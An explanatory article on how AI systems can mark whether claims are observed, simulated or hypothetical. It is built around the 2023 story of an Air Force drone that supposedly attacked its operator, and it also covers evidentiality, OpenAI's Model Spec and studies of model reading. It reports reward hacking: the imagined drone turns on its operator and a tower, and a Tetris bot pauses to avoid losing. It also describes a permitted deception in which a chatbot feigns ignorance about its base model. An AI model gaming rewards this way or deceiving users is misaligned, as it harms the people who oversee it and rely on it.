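# How AI systems should mark the difference between hypothetical, simulated and observed claims

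## What hypothetical, simulated and observed claims are

The epistemic status of a statement describes whether the speaker observed what it says, heard it from someone else, inferred it, got it from a simulation or merely supposed it. Status does not determine whether the statement is true, since even an eyewitness can be wrong. It matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, read and write every kind of claim, and in English the same past-tense sentence can express any of them. "The drone attacked its operator" could come from a news report, a simulator's log or a seminar discussion. In 2023, the status of a story about a drone attacking its operator changed several times within about ten days, and journalists and fact-checkers recorded most of the changes.

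### The Hamilton case

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, put his talk under a heading that asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, was already here. The article said that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" hunt for surface-to-air missile sites while a human approved or rejected each strike. It quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". According to the article, training had rewarded the drone for destroying missiles, so it treated each rejection as an obstacle and attacked the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator,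 the drone in this account destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

No real drone did this, and the Air Force said no simulated drone did either. After the story spread, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said in Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation."

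The claim changed as it spread and was corrected. One tweet, shared hundreds of times, opened with "The Air Force trained an AI drone" and described the rest as if it had happened. The word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot, according to the description of it in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023). The update log of Vice's *AI-controlled drone goes rogue, kills human operator in USAF simulated test* shows two kinds of correction. On the evening of 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "killed" and added details to stress that no actual human had died. Overnight they revised the story again because the Air Force denied that it had run any simulation, and at 7:30 the next morning they added Hamilton's retraction. The evening correction changed the story from real to simulated, and the later ones changed it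 from simulated to hypothetical. Readers who saw only the first correction were left with a more careful account that was still false.

Smaller slips are easier to miss. Robinson and Bridgewater's report used a figure of speech in which the test "saw" a drone do something. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'*, an article written to report the denial, turned this into eyewitness testimony by writing that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test". Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, checked an Instagram video that contained the words "in simulations", but the claim rated false, that "an AI-led drone killed its operator", doesn't mention a simulation.

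Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people have done to it since. The description attached to *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) credits the thought experiment to "the service", but Hamilton had said it came from outside the military. Full Fact could not establish where outside the military it originated.

Corrections can also leave parts of the original claim in place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* has a corrected headline, but its web address still describes the drone as going "full terminator in air force test". The original article also remains below the update, including its questions about which fail-safes were in place during the test, although the test apparently never happened. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue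 AI-enabled drone* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it is "far, far harder to retract a story" than to put one out.

A status upgrade is a change that presents a claim as closer to observed fact than its source did. Stefanek said that others had taken Hamilton's comments out of context. That is hard to reconcile with the quote "We were training it in simulation", which describes a past event involving Hamilton's own team. If the society quoted him correctly, as his admission that he misspoke suggests, Hamilton made the biggest upgrade himself on stage, before any journalist reported the story.

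### Five kinds of claim

Five terms cover the cases, and a drone sentence can illustrate each of them.

- An observed claim rests on something the speaker or system perceived or measured. "I watched the drone hit the tower."
- A reported claim passes on what a source said, whether or not the speaker names the source. "The range officer says the drone hit the tower."
- An inferred claim is a conclusion from evidence. "The tower is down and there are drone parts in the rubble, so the drone hit it."
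- A simulated claim is about what happened inside a model of the world, such as a computer simulation or a staged test. "In the simulator, the drone hit the tower."
- A hypothetical claim holds under a supposition, as in a thought experiment, a scenario or a "what if" question. "Suppose the drone lost points for hitting its operator. It would hit the tower instead."

These categories necessarily overlap because some describe how the speaker knows something ("observed", "reported" and "inferred"), while others describe what sort of world the speaker is talking about ("simulated" and "hypothetical"). For example, "Hamilton said that a simulated drone killed its operator" is a reported claim about a simulated event.

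### What a simulation establishes

Simulated claims need extra care because every simulation involves two sets of facts. Jason Jones of Matrix Games, a small wargame publisher, told the conference in London about Gamebreaker, a project of the Pentagon research agency DARPA that pairs the company's game *Command* with an AI to search for the best mix of forces. Jones said the AI had explored "200 quadrillion game states". Someone with access to the logs could check that the program ran and searched, which is a fact about actual computers. If a certain mix of aircraft wins, that is a fact about *Command*, with its particular rules for radar and missiles. The claim that the same mix would win over a real sea is an inference, and it is only as good as the game's match to real conditions.

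The gap between simulation and reality sometimes hardly matters. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop about a bot that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose. The bot really did pause the game, and the claim is only about Tetris, so the result doesn't need to carry over to the physical world. The gap matters when someone goes on to claim that an armed drone would find the same kind of loophole.

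If the Air Force had run the simulation in Hamilton's story, "the drone killed its operator" would have divided into three claims in the same way. The first, that a learning program chose the action "attack the operator" during a particular training run, would be observed and worth knowing. The second, that the operator died, would be true only in the model. The third, that a real drone with these rewards would do the same, would be inferred and open to dispute. A thought experiment can't support the first claim, because no program chose anything. The operator dies because whoever composed the scenario reasoned or imagined that this would happen, so the outcome can't surprise its author in the way a simulation can surprise the people who run it.

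Thought experiments can still be useful. Scharre called Hamilton's a good one, because AI systems do sometimes behave in surprising ways and the military should think about that in advance. Hamilton stood by its lesson, saying "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to". But an argument that something could happen is weaker evidence than an instance of it happening, and the London audience heard the argument presented as if it had happened. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy director, put the stages in the right order when he praised the department for thinking through such issues "even before a simulation, let alone a future battlefield".

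Some exercises fall between those stages. Shanahan's first guess was that Hamilton meant what soldiers call a BOGGSAT, a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table", talking through a scenario. Such a discussion is a real event that participants can report accurately, but they decide how the scenario ends, so Shanahan classed it as a thought experiment.

### Which world, how known, how sure

Much of the confusion between hypothetical, simulated and observed claims comes from merging three questions: whether the claim is about the actual world, a simulated one or a supposed one; how the speaker knows it; and how sure the speaker is. The answer to each can change while the other two stay the same.

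The world a claim is about can change while the speaker's source and confidence stay the same. An engineer who says "I watched the drone hit the tower" may have been standing on a test range or sitting at a simulator screen, and in both cases she saw the hit and is certain of it. "The drone hit the tower, I saw it" and "The drone hit the tower, the range officer told me" are both fully confident claims about the actual world, and differ only in how the speaker knows. "Judging by the rubble, the drone must have hit the tower" and "Judging by the rubble, the drone may have hit the tower" differ only in confidence, since both are inferences about the actual world from the same rubble.

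The drone affair illustrates that last contrast. Hamilton and Shanahan were both reasoning about the same supposed scenario. Hamilton called the drone's revolt a "plausible outcome". Shanahan said "it couldn't have happened", then softened this to say he didn't think it could have happened the way Hamilton described. Neither man had observed anything, and they disagreed only about how sure to be.

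Hedging a claim doesn't mark it as hypothetical. If someone had edited the viral tweet to read "the drone may have attacked its operator", it would still have been a claim about a real event, only a more doubtful one. A hypothetical claim can also be certain, as in "If the field were a square with sides of three metres, its area would be nine square metres". Words like "might" and "possibly" show how sure the speaker is, while words like "suppose" and "in the simulator" set up a frame, the stretch of text within which readers should take claims as supposed, fictional or simulated. A sentence copied out of its frame loses that information, even if every word is kept.

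### Evidentiality

Linguists use the term evidentiality for the question of how a speaker knows what they are saying. English speakers can indicate this with "I saw" or "apparently", but they don't have to. Kittilä notes in an overview titled *Evidentiality* that all languages have some way to do this, if only verbs like "see". Some languages also have grammatical evidentials, which are markers used specifically to give the source of information. Aikhenvald (2004), in a work also titled *Evidentiality*, examined grammars of more than 500 languages and put the share with such markers at about a quarter.

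Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Amazonia, has five verb endings that mark how the speaker knows something, and a grammatical statement about the present or past must use one of them. Aikhenvald illustrates them in *Tenets of the 'unseen'* with a sentence about an uncle frying chicken. The verb takes one ending if the speaker can see him doing it, and another if the speaker only smells the chicken. It takes the inferred ending if the speaker relies on a trace, such as grease on the uncle's hands. It takes the assumed ending if there is no such trace and the speaker reasons only that he earns enough to afford chicken and looks as though he has eaten well. The fifth ending is used when the speaker heard about it from someone else. When several sources are available, what the speaker saw takes precedence over everything else. Misusing the endings can bring an accusation of incompetence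 or even sorcery.

In English, as in the languages this literature describes, a source marker has no direct connection with truth. Aikhenvald (2023) points out in *Speaking about knowledge* that a speaker can lie by deliberately choosing the wrong evidential. A grammar like Tariana's would have forced Hamilton to mark a source, but he could still have marked the wrong one.

A source marker need not express doubt. In Estonian, the reported form suggests that the speaker won't vouch for the statement, but in Shipibo-Konibo, a language with four evidentials, it carries no such hint. Aikhenvald warns that translating a reported marker into English as "they say" adds a doubt that the original may lack. A writer in English can likewise make a well-established result sound doubtful by attributing it with "reportedly".

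Finally, people can argue about a source separately from the content. In a Wanka Quechua exchange that Aikhenvald quotes, one speaker uses the reported marker to say that the other is said to have entered his house. The other demands to know who says so. The answer switches to the marker for direct evidence: lots of people saw you. Speakers query and correct evidentials in this way, but Aikhenvald finds no record of them doing so with markers of certainty in such languages. The same seems true of English, where someone can check the answer to "Who told you?" but mostly can't check the answer to "How sure are you?"

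Evidentials do not mark whether a claim is about the real world or some other one. In Tariana, actions in dreams take the same non-visual ending as a smell of frying, and a legend heard from others takes the same reported ending as the news about the uncle. Grammarians treat the contrast between real and unreal events as a separate category, called reality status. Aikhenvald mentions it in a footnote but sets it aside, partly because so little is known about how it interacts with other ways of marking knowledge. Evidentiality is therefore a well-developed model for only one of the three questions. Researchers have begun to test language models on it, but a system that copied it would still have no way to mark a claim as being about a simulation.

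### Event factuality

The other tradition comes from computational linguistics. In 2009 Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published FactBank, a collection of news texts in which annotators marked how each event is presented: as certain, probable or possible, as having happened or not, or with no commitment at all. They marked this separately for each source in the text. In "Stefanek said that the Air Force had run no such simulation", Stefanek presents it as certain that the simulation did not happen, while the writer of the sentence takes no position. The War Zone's reporter went further and openly doubted how much a headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at one base. A single factuality score for the sentence would have merged the spokesperson's certainty with the reporter's reservations.

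Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, draw on this work and on a later typology by György Szarvas and colleagues to distinguish epistemic from hypothetical uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, which "may" expresses, means there is too little information to tell whether a statement is true. Hypothetical uncertainty, which "if" creates, remains even after we learn whether the statement is true. Their hypothetical category is broader than the hypothetical claim defined above because it also includes questions, vague attributions and phrases such as "I believe". Such phrases can change what a statement is about. The paper's example, "Some people believe the earth is flat", is true because it is about people's beliefs rather than the earth.

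Factuality annotation records who the source is and how sure that source is, but it records less about which world a claim describes. It can mark that an event did not happen, or that nobody has committed to whether it happened, but it has no value for "happened, in a simulator". Anyone who designs tags for AI output from these two traditions has to add a separate field for the world.

The table tags four versions of the drone sentence on all three questions.

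| Version | Which world | How the speaker knows | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose a drone earned points only for kills and its operator kept calling it off. It might attack the operator." | Supposed | By reasoning | Possible |
| "We trained a drone in simulation, and it attacked its operator." | Simulated | By observing the run | Certain |
| "A colonel says a drone attacked its operator in a simulated test." | Simulated | From a report by an identified source | The colonel is certain, the writer uncommitted |
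| "The drone attacked its operator." | Actual, for want of any other frame | Not stated | Certain |

Hamilton later said he had meant something like the version that begins with "Suppose". The society quoted him as saying something close to "We trained a drone in simulation", which was false. With "A colonel says" in front, the sentence was true on the day the story broke, although no simulation had run.

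## When an assistant needs to mark a claim's status

Novelists and satirists write false sentences without lying, so an honesty rule for an AI system has to distinguish false sentences that deceive from those that don't. OpenAI attempts this in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave.

### OpenAI's honesty rules

In the "Do not lie" section of the Spec version published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) says that by default the assistant should not mislead the user, the developer who built the application, or third parties. Lying here covers both making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The assistant should also volunteer what it knows, how sure it is, what it can do and what it has done, especially when this might surprise a reasonable user or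 affect their decisions.

Deliberately cutting the words "in simulation" from a report would usually be a lie of omission under this rule. An assistant that drops them by accident hasn't lied, but it has broken a separate rule that its factual claims about the world should be correct. That second rule doesn't apply where a reasonable user "would not expect veracity", and OpenAI lists creative writing, roleplay and counterfactual reasoning as examples.

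In OpenAI's example of the exception, a user writing a satirical article on the economy asks the assistant to make up some official statistics. The approved answer supplies a quotation in which the Ministry of Finance reports unemployment of 2.3% and a 50% drop in inflation. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The answer ends by offering more "fictional figures", which partly marks the statistics as invented, but this label is outside the quotation that the user will copy. If someone pasted the quotation into an email, it would look like news.

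OpenAI also permits some real lies. In another example, a developer tells a chatbot named Fred to deflect or claim ignorance if users ask whether it is based on GPT-4, and the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. This user expects the truth. OpenAI allows the answer because developers and users can override the rule against lying, though only by explicit instruction. Defaults like truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Satire needs no override because it deceives nobody. A developer could presumably use the override to have simulated results presented as real, although OpenAI warns that misleading others with a model's output may break its usage policies.

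The Spec's advice on uncertainty is about how sure the assistant is, not whether a claim is hypothetical, simulated or observed. The rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". OpenAI also ranks outcomes, from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong one at the bottom. That ranking doesn't apply to the death rate of an invented virus, because there is no right answer.

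In an example that comes closer to marking status, a user asks why Acme wants to buy another firm. The answer OpenAI approves separates what reports suggest from what the assistant is guessing, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the motive as fact and another that calls it all "just speculation at this point". The second is cautious, but a reader couldn't tell from it that any reports exist.

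OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. It announced the latest revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI calls the Spec a target that its models don't yet fully meet, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how closely they follow it.

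### Asserting, supposing and pretending

The idea behind the satire example goes back at least to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. Someone who asserts "the drone attacked its operator" presents this as true, but someone who says "if the drone attacked its operator, the fail-safes didn't work" uses the same words without claiming that an attack took place. In *The Thought* (1918), Frege wrote that an actor's assertions on stage are no more real than stage thunder.

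Frege also saw that adding the word "true" doesn't make a sentence an assertion if it wasn't one already. An actor can say "this is really true", and the line is still part of the play. A status marker inside a fiction, such as the opening line "The following events are real", has the same weakness. The writer has to put the marker outside the fiction, where they are speaking in earnest.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation in terms of common ground, which is what the participants take for granted for the time being. In *Assertion* (1978), he treated an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which succeeds unless someone objects. Speakers add a supposition only temporarily, to see what follows from it, and then remove it. They misunderstand each other if one removes it and the other doesn't.

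A claim can also become accepted in a conversation without anyone asserting it. A user who asks "How did the Air Force's drone kill its operator?" assumes the killing happened, and an assistant that answers by describing the attack has accepted that assumption. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified in the Spec how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

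Pretence differs from supposition because the next event in a story needn't follow from the last one. David Lewis, in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), suggested that "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is often short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". Dropping the prefix does no harm while everyone is talking about the stories, but it causes mistakes when someone combines the shortened sentences with sentences about the real world. Lewis pointed out that the only building at Holmes's address, 221B Baker Street, was a bank, but it doesn't follow that Holmes lived in a bank.

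Lewis also argued that fictions contain so many truths because readers fill in a story from the real world wherever the story doesn't override it. Conan Doyle never had to write that Holmes lacks a third nostril, for example. Planning scenarios rely heavily on this. One paragraph may contain a real hospital, the real symptoms of flu and an invented death toll. The difference hardly matters during the exercise, but afterwards a reader who treats all three as real, or all three as invented, will be wrong about at least one.

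Supposition and pretence leave us with different claims when they end. "Suppose the drone lost points for hitting its operator. It would hit the tower" leaves the conditional "if the drone lost points that way, it would hit the tower", which is about the actual world and can be disputed. A story leaves a sentence with Lewis's prefix, "in the story, the drone hit the tower", which is true simply because someone wrote the story that way. Hamilton could honestly have told the London audience either the conditional or the prefixed sentence.

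### Where a claim leaves its frame

A marker is informative only if the reader would otherwise get the claim's status wrong. This suggests that an assistant needs to mark a claim when the claim is about to reach a person or program that doesn't know the context it was made in and would take it for something closer to observed fact. OpenAI doesn't state this rule, but it fits the company's phrase about a reasonable expectation of truth. A marker is redundant when the request already makes the claim's status clear. For example, when a user in the 2025 Spec asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the approved answer argues for it without a reminder that it was asked to.

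Claims probably lose their frame most often in summaries. A single sentence at the top of a document may establish that everything below is a scenario, and a summary can keep the events but omit that sentence. Quotation removes the frame more abruptly, as happened with the satirical statistics. A saved claim reaches a later reader, who may be the assistant itself in a new session.

A long chat can lose the message that shows how to read the rest, even if nobody saves or quotes anything. OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec that ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long for the model to process, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. If the user asked for fiction in the first message and that message is gone, the model may see only the fiction and not the request for it.

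Actions taken in a simulation can also have real effects. An AI agent playing a hospital administrator in an exercise can place a real order if someone has connected it to the real purchasing system. The October 2026 Spec, which calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), has a new rule for this. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, GPT must assume that any side effects of its actions are real, even if the task looks like a simulation or is described as one. Mowshowitz found it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since if those count as real, all the effects must.

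An assistant that can't tell whether an action is real should assume that it is, but the cautious assumption about a claim is that it isn't real. For example, if the assistant can't tell whether a death toll came from a news report or a scenario, it shouldn't present the number as a count of actual deaths.

A user may also forward an answer to a colleague, or switch from exploring a scenario to asking about the real world. Someone who has spent an hour on a scenario and then asks "Could that really happen?" expects a factual answer.

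When an assistant can't add a note beside a text, the marker has to be part of the text itself. For example, if a developer asks for "just the translation", OpenAI wants the assistant to deliver it without comment. OpenAI also wants the assistant to make no unrequested changes to a text, such as dropping "in the exercise" from a sentence.

### A pandemic scenario and a briefing note

Suppose a planner at a hospital in a port city asks an assistant for a pandemic scenario to use in a staff exercise, and mentions that the hospital has 40 ventilators. In the assistant's scenario, a new strain of influenza arrives on a cargo ship on 3 March, the health minister resigns, and by 20 March 65 patients need ventilators at once. The scenario also mentions that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, which is true. The assistant doesn't need to mark the status of any of these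 claims, or of those in its next few answers, which add a second wave and a speech by the new minister.

Then the planner asks whether 65 patients is realistic. This question is about actual hospitals, so the assistant should say that it chose the number to make the exercise difficult, if it did, and then give whatever evidence it has about real outbreaks. If it replied that the virus spreads unusually fast, it would be answering from inside the scenario.

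Next, the planner asks for a briefing note for a colleague who buys the hospital's equipment. The assistant might write:

> By 20 March, 65 patients needed ventilators. The hospital has 40, leaving a shortfall of 25. We should arrange to borrow more from neighbouring hospitals.

Every figure in the note matches the scenario, but the colleague hasn't seen the scenario and would reasonably think there was a crisis. The planner might forward the note without noticing the problem, because the planner knows the outbreak is invented and reads the note with that in mind. OpenAI's satire example depends on what the user expects, but here the person who could be misled is a third party, whom the rule against lying also covers.

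A better note would be:

> In the scenario for our June exercise, 65 patients need ventilators at once. The hospital has 40, so it would be 25 short. The 65 is an assumption, not a forecast. We should consider arranging to borrow more from neighbouring hospitals.

The opening phrase shows that the 65 patients are part of a scenario, and "would be" shows that the shortfall is too. The 40 ventilators need no marker because they exist and the colleague can count them. The sentence about the assumption is worth including because the colleague may spend money based on the note. The colleague has a real decision to make about borrowing ventilators, and the scenario supports the recommendation only to the extent that 65 patients is a plausible number.

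The better note avoids the confusion with fewer than twenty extra words. A banner reading "Everything below is fictional" would have been quicker to write, but it would have wrongly labeled the 40 ventilators as fictional, and the 1918 pandemic too if the note had mentioned it.

### The case against frequent marking

Many users already think chatbots add too many caveats. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told the assistant to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that it is an AI, because they make the conversation less efficient and may seem condescending. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback in the release notes. An assistant that marked the status of every claim would bring back much of what these users complained about.

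Markers add clutter, but their other drawbacks are worse. They can ruin fiction, for example when a detective stops to mention that the murder is imaginary. Staff in an exercise will find it hard to play their parts if every message begins with "hypothetically".

Readers also stop noticing warnings that they see too often. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts in software for prescribing drugs. Some of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often the right decision, but a doctor who gets into the habit may also override an important one.

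Some hedges protect the speaker more than they help the reader. If every reply ends with "This answer may contain errors", the company can point to the warning when a reply is wrong, but the reader still doesn't know which sentence to doubt.

The natural reply is to put markers only where a claim changes frame. In the hospital conversation, this means one marker when the planner asks about realism and a couple in the briefing note. The scenario itself contains no markers, so the objection about spoiled fiction no longer applies. Using so few markers also reduces clutter and gives readers less to tune out. A frame marker is harder to use as self-protection than a general caveat, because it is a specific statement that someone can check. For example, "in the scenario" would be false if the 65 patients were real.

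Even so, the assistant often can't know where its text will end up. The planner may paste a page of the scenario into an email without asking for a briefing note. The risk is small for most fiction but larger for text that imitates a genuine document, such as a fake news bulletin or lab report. It makes sense to put a marker in that kind of document itself, even if this makes it somewhat less realistic. Organisers of emergency exercises already do this when they begin and end their messages with "This is an exercise".

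### How readers respond to markers

User feedback about caveats is evidence of what people like, which may differ from what helps them understand. Experiments on understanding mostly concern warnings and expressions of doubt, so they provide only indirect evidence about marking claims as hypothetical, simulated or observed.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. So readers respond to short markers, and the wording matters. But the study tested markers of confidence, and readers might respond differently to a phrase like "in the simulator".

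Marking some claims can also change how people read the unmarked ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed people news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. These participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. Apparently they took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked them. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified.

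If an assistant marks claims only where the frame changes, and does so reliably, readers will learn to trust its unmarked sentences, and an occasional missed marker will mislead them more than it would have before. This policy still seems better than marking nothing, because people already tend to read an unmarked past-tense sentence as a report of something that happened. But an assistant that catches only half of the changes could do harm by marking that half.

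In *Learning Errors from Fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tested a warning similar to a frame. Students read short stories that contained some false statements about the world, then took a general knowledge test. They repeated some of the stories' errors in their answers, and warning them that the stories might contain errors didn't reduce how often they did so. In a later experiment, students who pressed a key each time they noticed an error while reading repeated fewer errors, but still repeated some.

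These students knew they were reading fiction, so the results limit the claim that markers are redundant inside an agreed frame. Lewis's account suggests that the students accepted the false statements because they were about background facts, which readers expect a story to borrow from the real world. Hospital staff are unlikely to remember the cargo ship as a real event, but they could easily come away believing a false incubation period for influenza. An assistant writing the scenario should therefore either keep such facts accurate or tell the planner which ones it has changed.

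## Whether models can tell the difference when they read

An assistant can mark a claim that leaves its frame only if it noticed the frame. A model that reads "if the drone lost points, it would hit the tower" as a report of a real event will pass on the mistake, however good its rules for marking are. Researchers have tested parts of this ability in three ways: by examining the numbers inside a model, by asking it directly about a claim's status or source, and by changing the status or source to see whether some other answer changes. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

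### Possible and impossible events

The closest tests of whether models track which world a claim is about only check whether models can tell if an event could happen in ours. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences that differ in one word. "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" describes an odd event, and replacing "explorer" with "brake" makes the event impossible. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole sentence. A model was scored as correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one.

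The study tested 35 models that had no chat training, using 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison. The models did well when the possible event was also a typical one, such as a doctor rather than a stamp discovering a cure. On pairs like explorer and brake, every model scored at or below chance, because the association between "brake" and cars outweighed the impossibility. Size didn't help, since no model in the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, rose above chance on these pairs at any point in its training. All the impossible sentences described an object doing something that only a person or animal can do, so models might do better or worse on other kinds of impossibility.

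In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that models hold more information about possibility than these probabilities suggest. They sorted events into four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday", which makes no sense). Then they looked for each distinction in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes for every word at every layer of its network.

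The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on two matching sentences, such as one about building a bridge out of steel and one about building it out of soup. Record the hidden state at each sentence's full stop.
2. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The result reflects the difference between possible and impossible, but also the difference between steel and soup.
3. Repeat this for many pairs and average the results. Whatever is peculiar to steel and soup tends to cancel out, and whatever the pairs have in common remains. The average is a modal difference vector, which is a direction in the space of hidden states.
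4. To classify a new pair, multiply each sentence's hidden state by the vector, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the possible one.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. If the steel sentence gives (3, 1) and the soup sentence gives (1, 2), their difference is (2, −1). If the ice sentence gives (2, 4) and the fire sentence gives (0, 3), their difference is (2, 1). Averaging the two differences cancels the second numbers and gives (2, 0), so only the first number in a hidden state affects its total. If "Someone cleaned a car" gives (4, 1) and "Someone cleaned a cloud" gives (1, 5), their totals are 8 and 2, and the car sentence counts as possible.

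In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested on new datasets. They also worked on pairs like the explorer-and-brake one, where sentence probability was systematically misleading. Results for smaller models were mixed. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear, both during training and as models got larger.

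The vectors also tracked human opinion. In an earlier study, only 5% of people said it was possible that someone was about to clean a cloud. A classifier using vectors from Gemma-2-9B gave a 9% chance that it was possible, while one using the same model's sentence probabilities gave 57%. People were split on staying awake for five days, with 53% calling it possible, and the vector-based classifier gave 67%.

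### Why a model's output can ignore what it represents

Timing is part of the explanation. A model computes the probability of "brake" before processing that word, so the probability reflects what the model expected. The hidden state at the full stop is computed after the model has read the whole sentence, and can reflect what the sentence describes.

The output also combines many influences. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and after "the car was given a parking ticket by the", a word related to cars is usually a good guess. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency also matters. Information about possibility can therefore be present in the hidden state but have little effect on the predicted word.

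Finding a direction with labelled examples doesn't prove that the model uses it. Lepori and colleagues tested this by multiplying the vectors by five and adding them to a model's hidden states while it was generating text. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon", but with the vector for impossible events added, it produced "new song" and "video game". The direction can evidently affect the output, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary, and such a large change to the hidden states reveals little about how much the direction matters in ordinary use.

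The larger limitation is that knowing an event is possible doesn't tell a model whether it was observed, simulated or hypothetical. A drone attack on an operator is possible whether it happened on a test range, happened in a simulation or was imagined by a colonel preparing a talk. A good planning scenario consists almost entirely of possible events. To recognise one as a scenario, a model would need to represent how supposed or simulated events differ from actual ones, and neither team looked for a direction that represents either difference.

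### Suppositions and invented premises

Readers usually have to recognise a supposition from words like "if" and "suppose", since the content itself may be ordinary. In 2024, even the leading models often missed these words. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral on sentences about invented peoples and things, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. One sentence described what would follow if "the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights". The correct response to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" was "None", meaning that the text doesn't contain the answer.

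All the models handled plain statements almost perfectly but did far worse with conditionals and with "might have fought". About 95% of ChatGPT's errors on sentences that weren't plain affirmative statements came from answering as if they were. In the Zogloxian example, this error means answering "women's rights".

These items mix conditionals, which are hypothetical in the sense used so far, with uncertain claims about the actual past, such as "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights". The required format also didn't allow "perhaps women's rights", a sensible reply to the version with "might", though this doesn't excuse the errors on conditionals.

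The models did even worse when the supposed statement matched something they had learned in training. This suggests they may struggle with realistic scenarios, which put suppositions next to familiar facts. Asking a follow-up question about whether the text really contained evidence for the answer raised most models' scores more than instructions alone did. So when checking an answer, the models could sometimes catch a supposition they had missed when giving it. The models in this study are now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

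A newer experiment concerns suppositions in the user's question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an invented premise to each question in a set of arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jones has 14 items of unknown price, and the question asks for the total in dollars. Given the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. Given the equally unsupported premise that "Jones sells each of them for $3", which supplied the missing price, the same model answered 42.

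Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, tested on 150 problems per condition, showed the same pattern. When the premise was usable, they called the question unanswerable less often, by 8 to 30 percentage points, and committed to an answer more often, by 9 to 37 points. The largest model, Gemma-4-26B, called 91% of questions unanswerable when given a useless premise about someone in the problem, and 79% when given a usable one.

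Calculating the total isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who writes "given that" can stipulate a price, and Madiraju points out that the main experiment didn't tell the models to reject premises. An honest answer includes the condition, as in "at $3 each, the total is $42." "The answer is 42" omits it, which can cause harm only when someone copies the number without the question.

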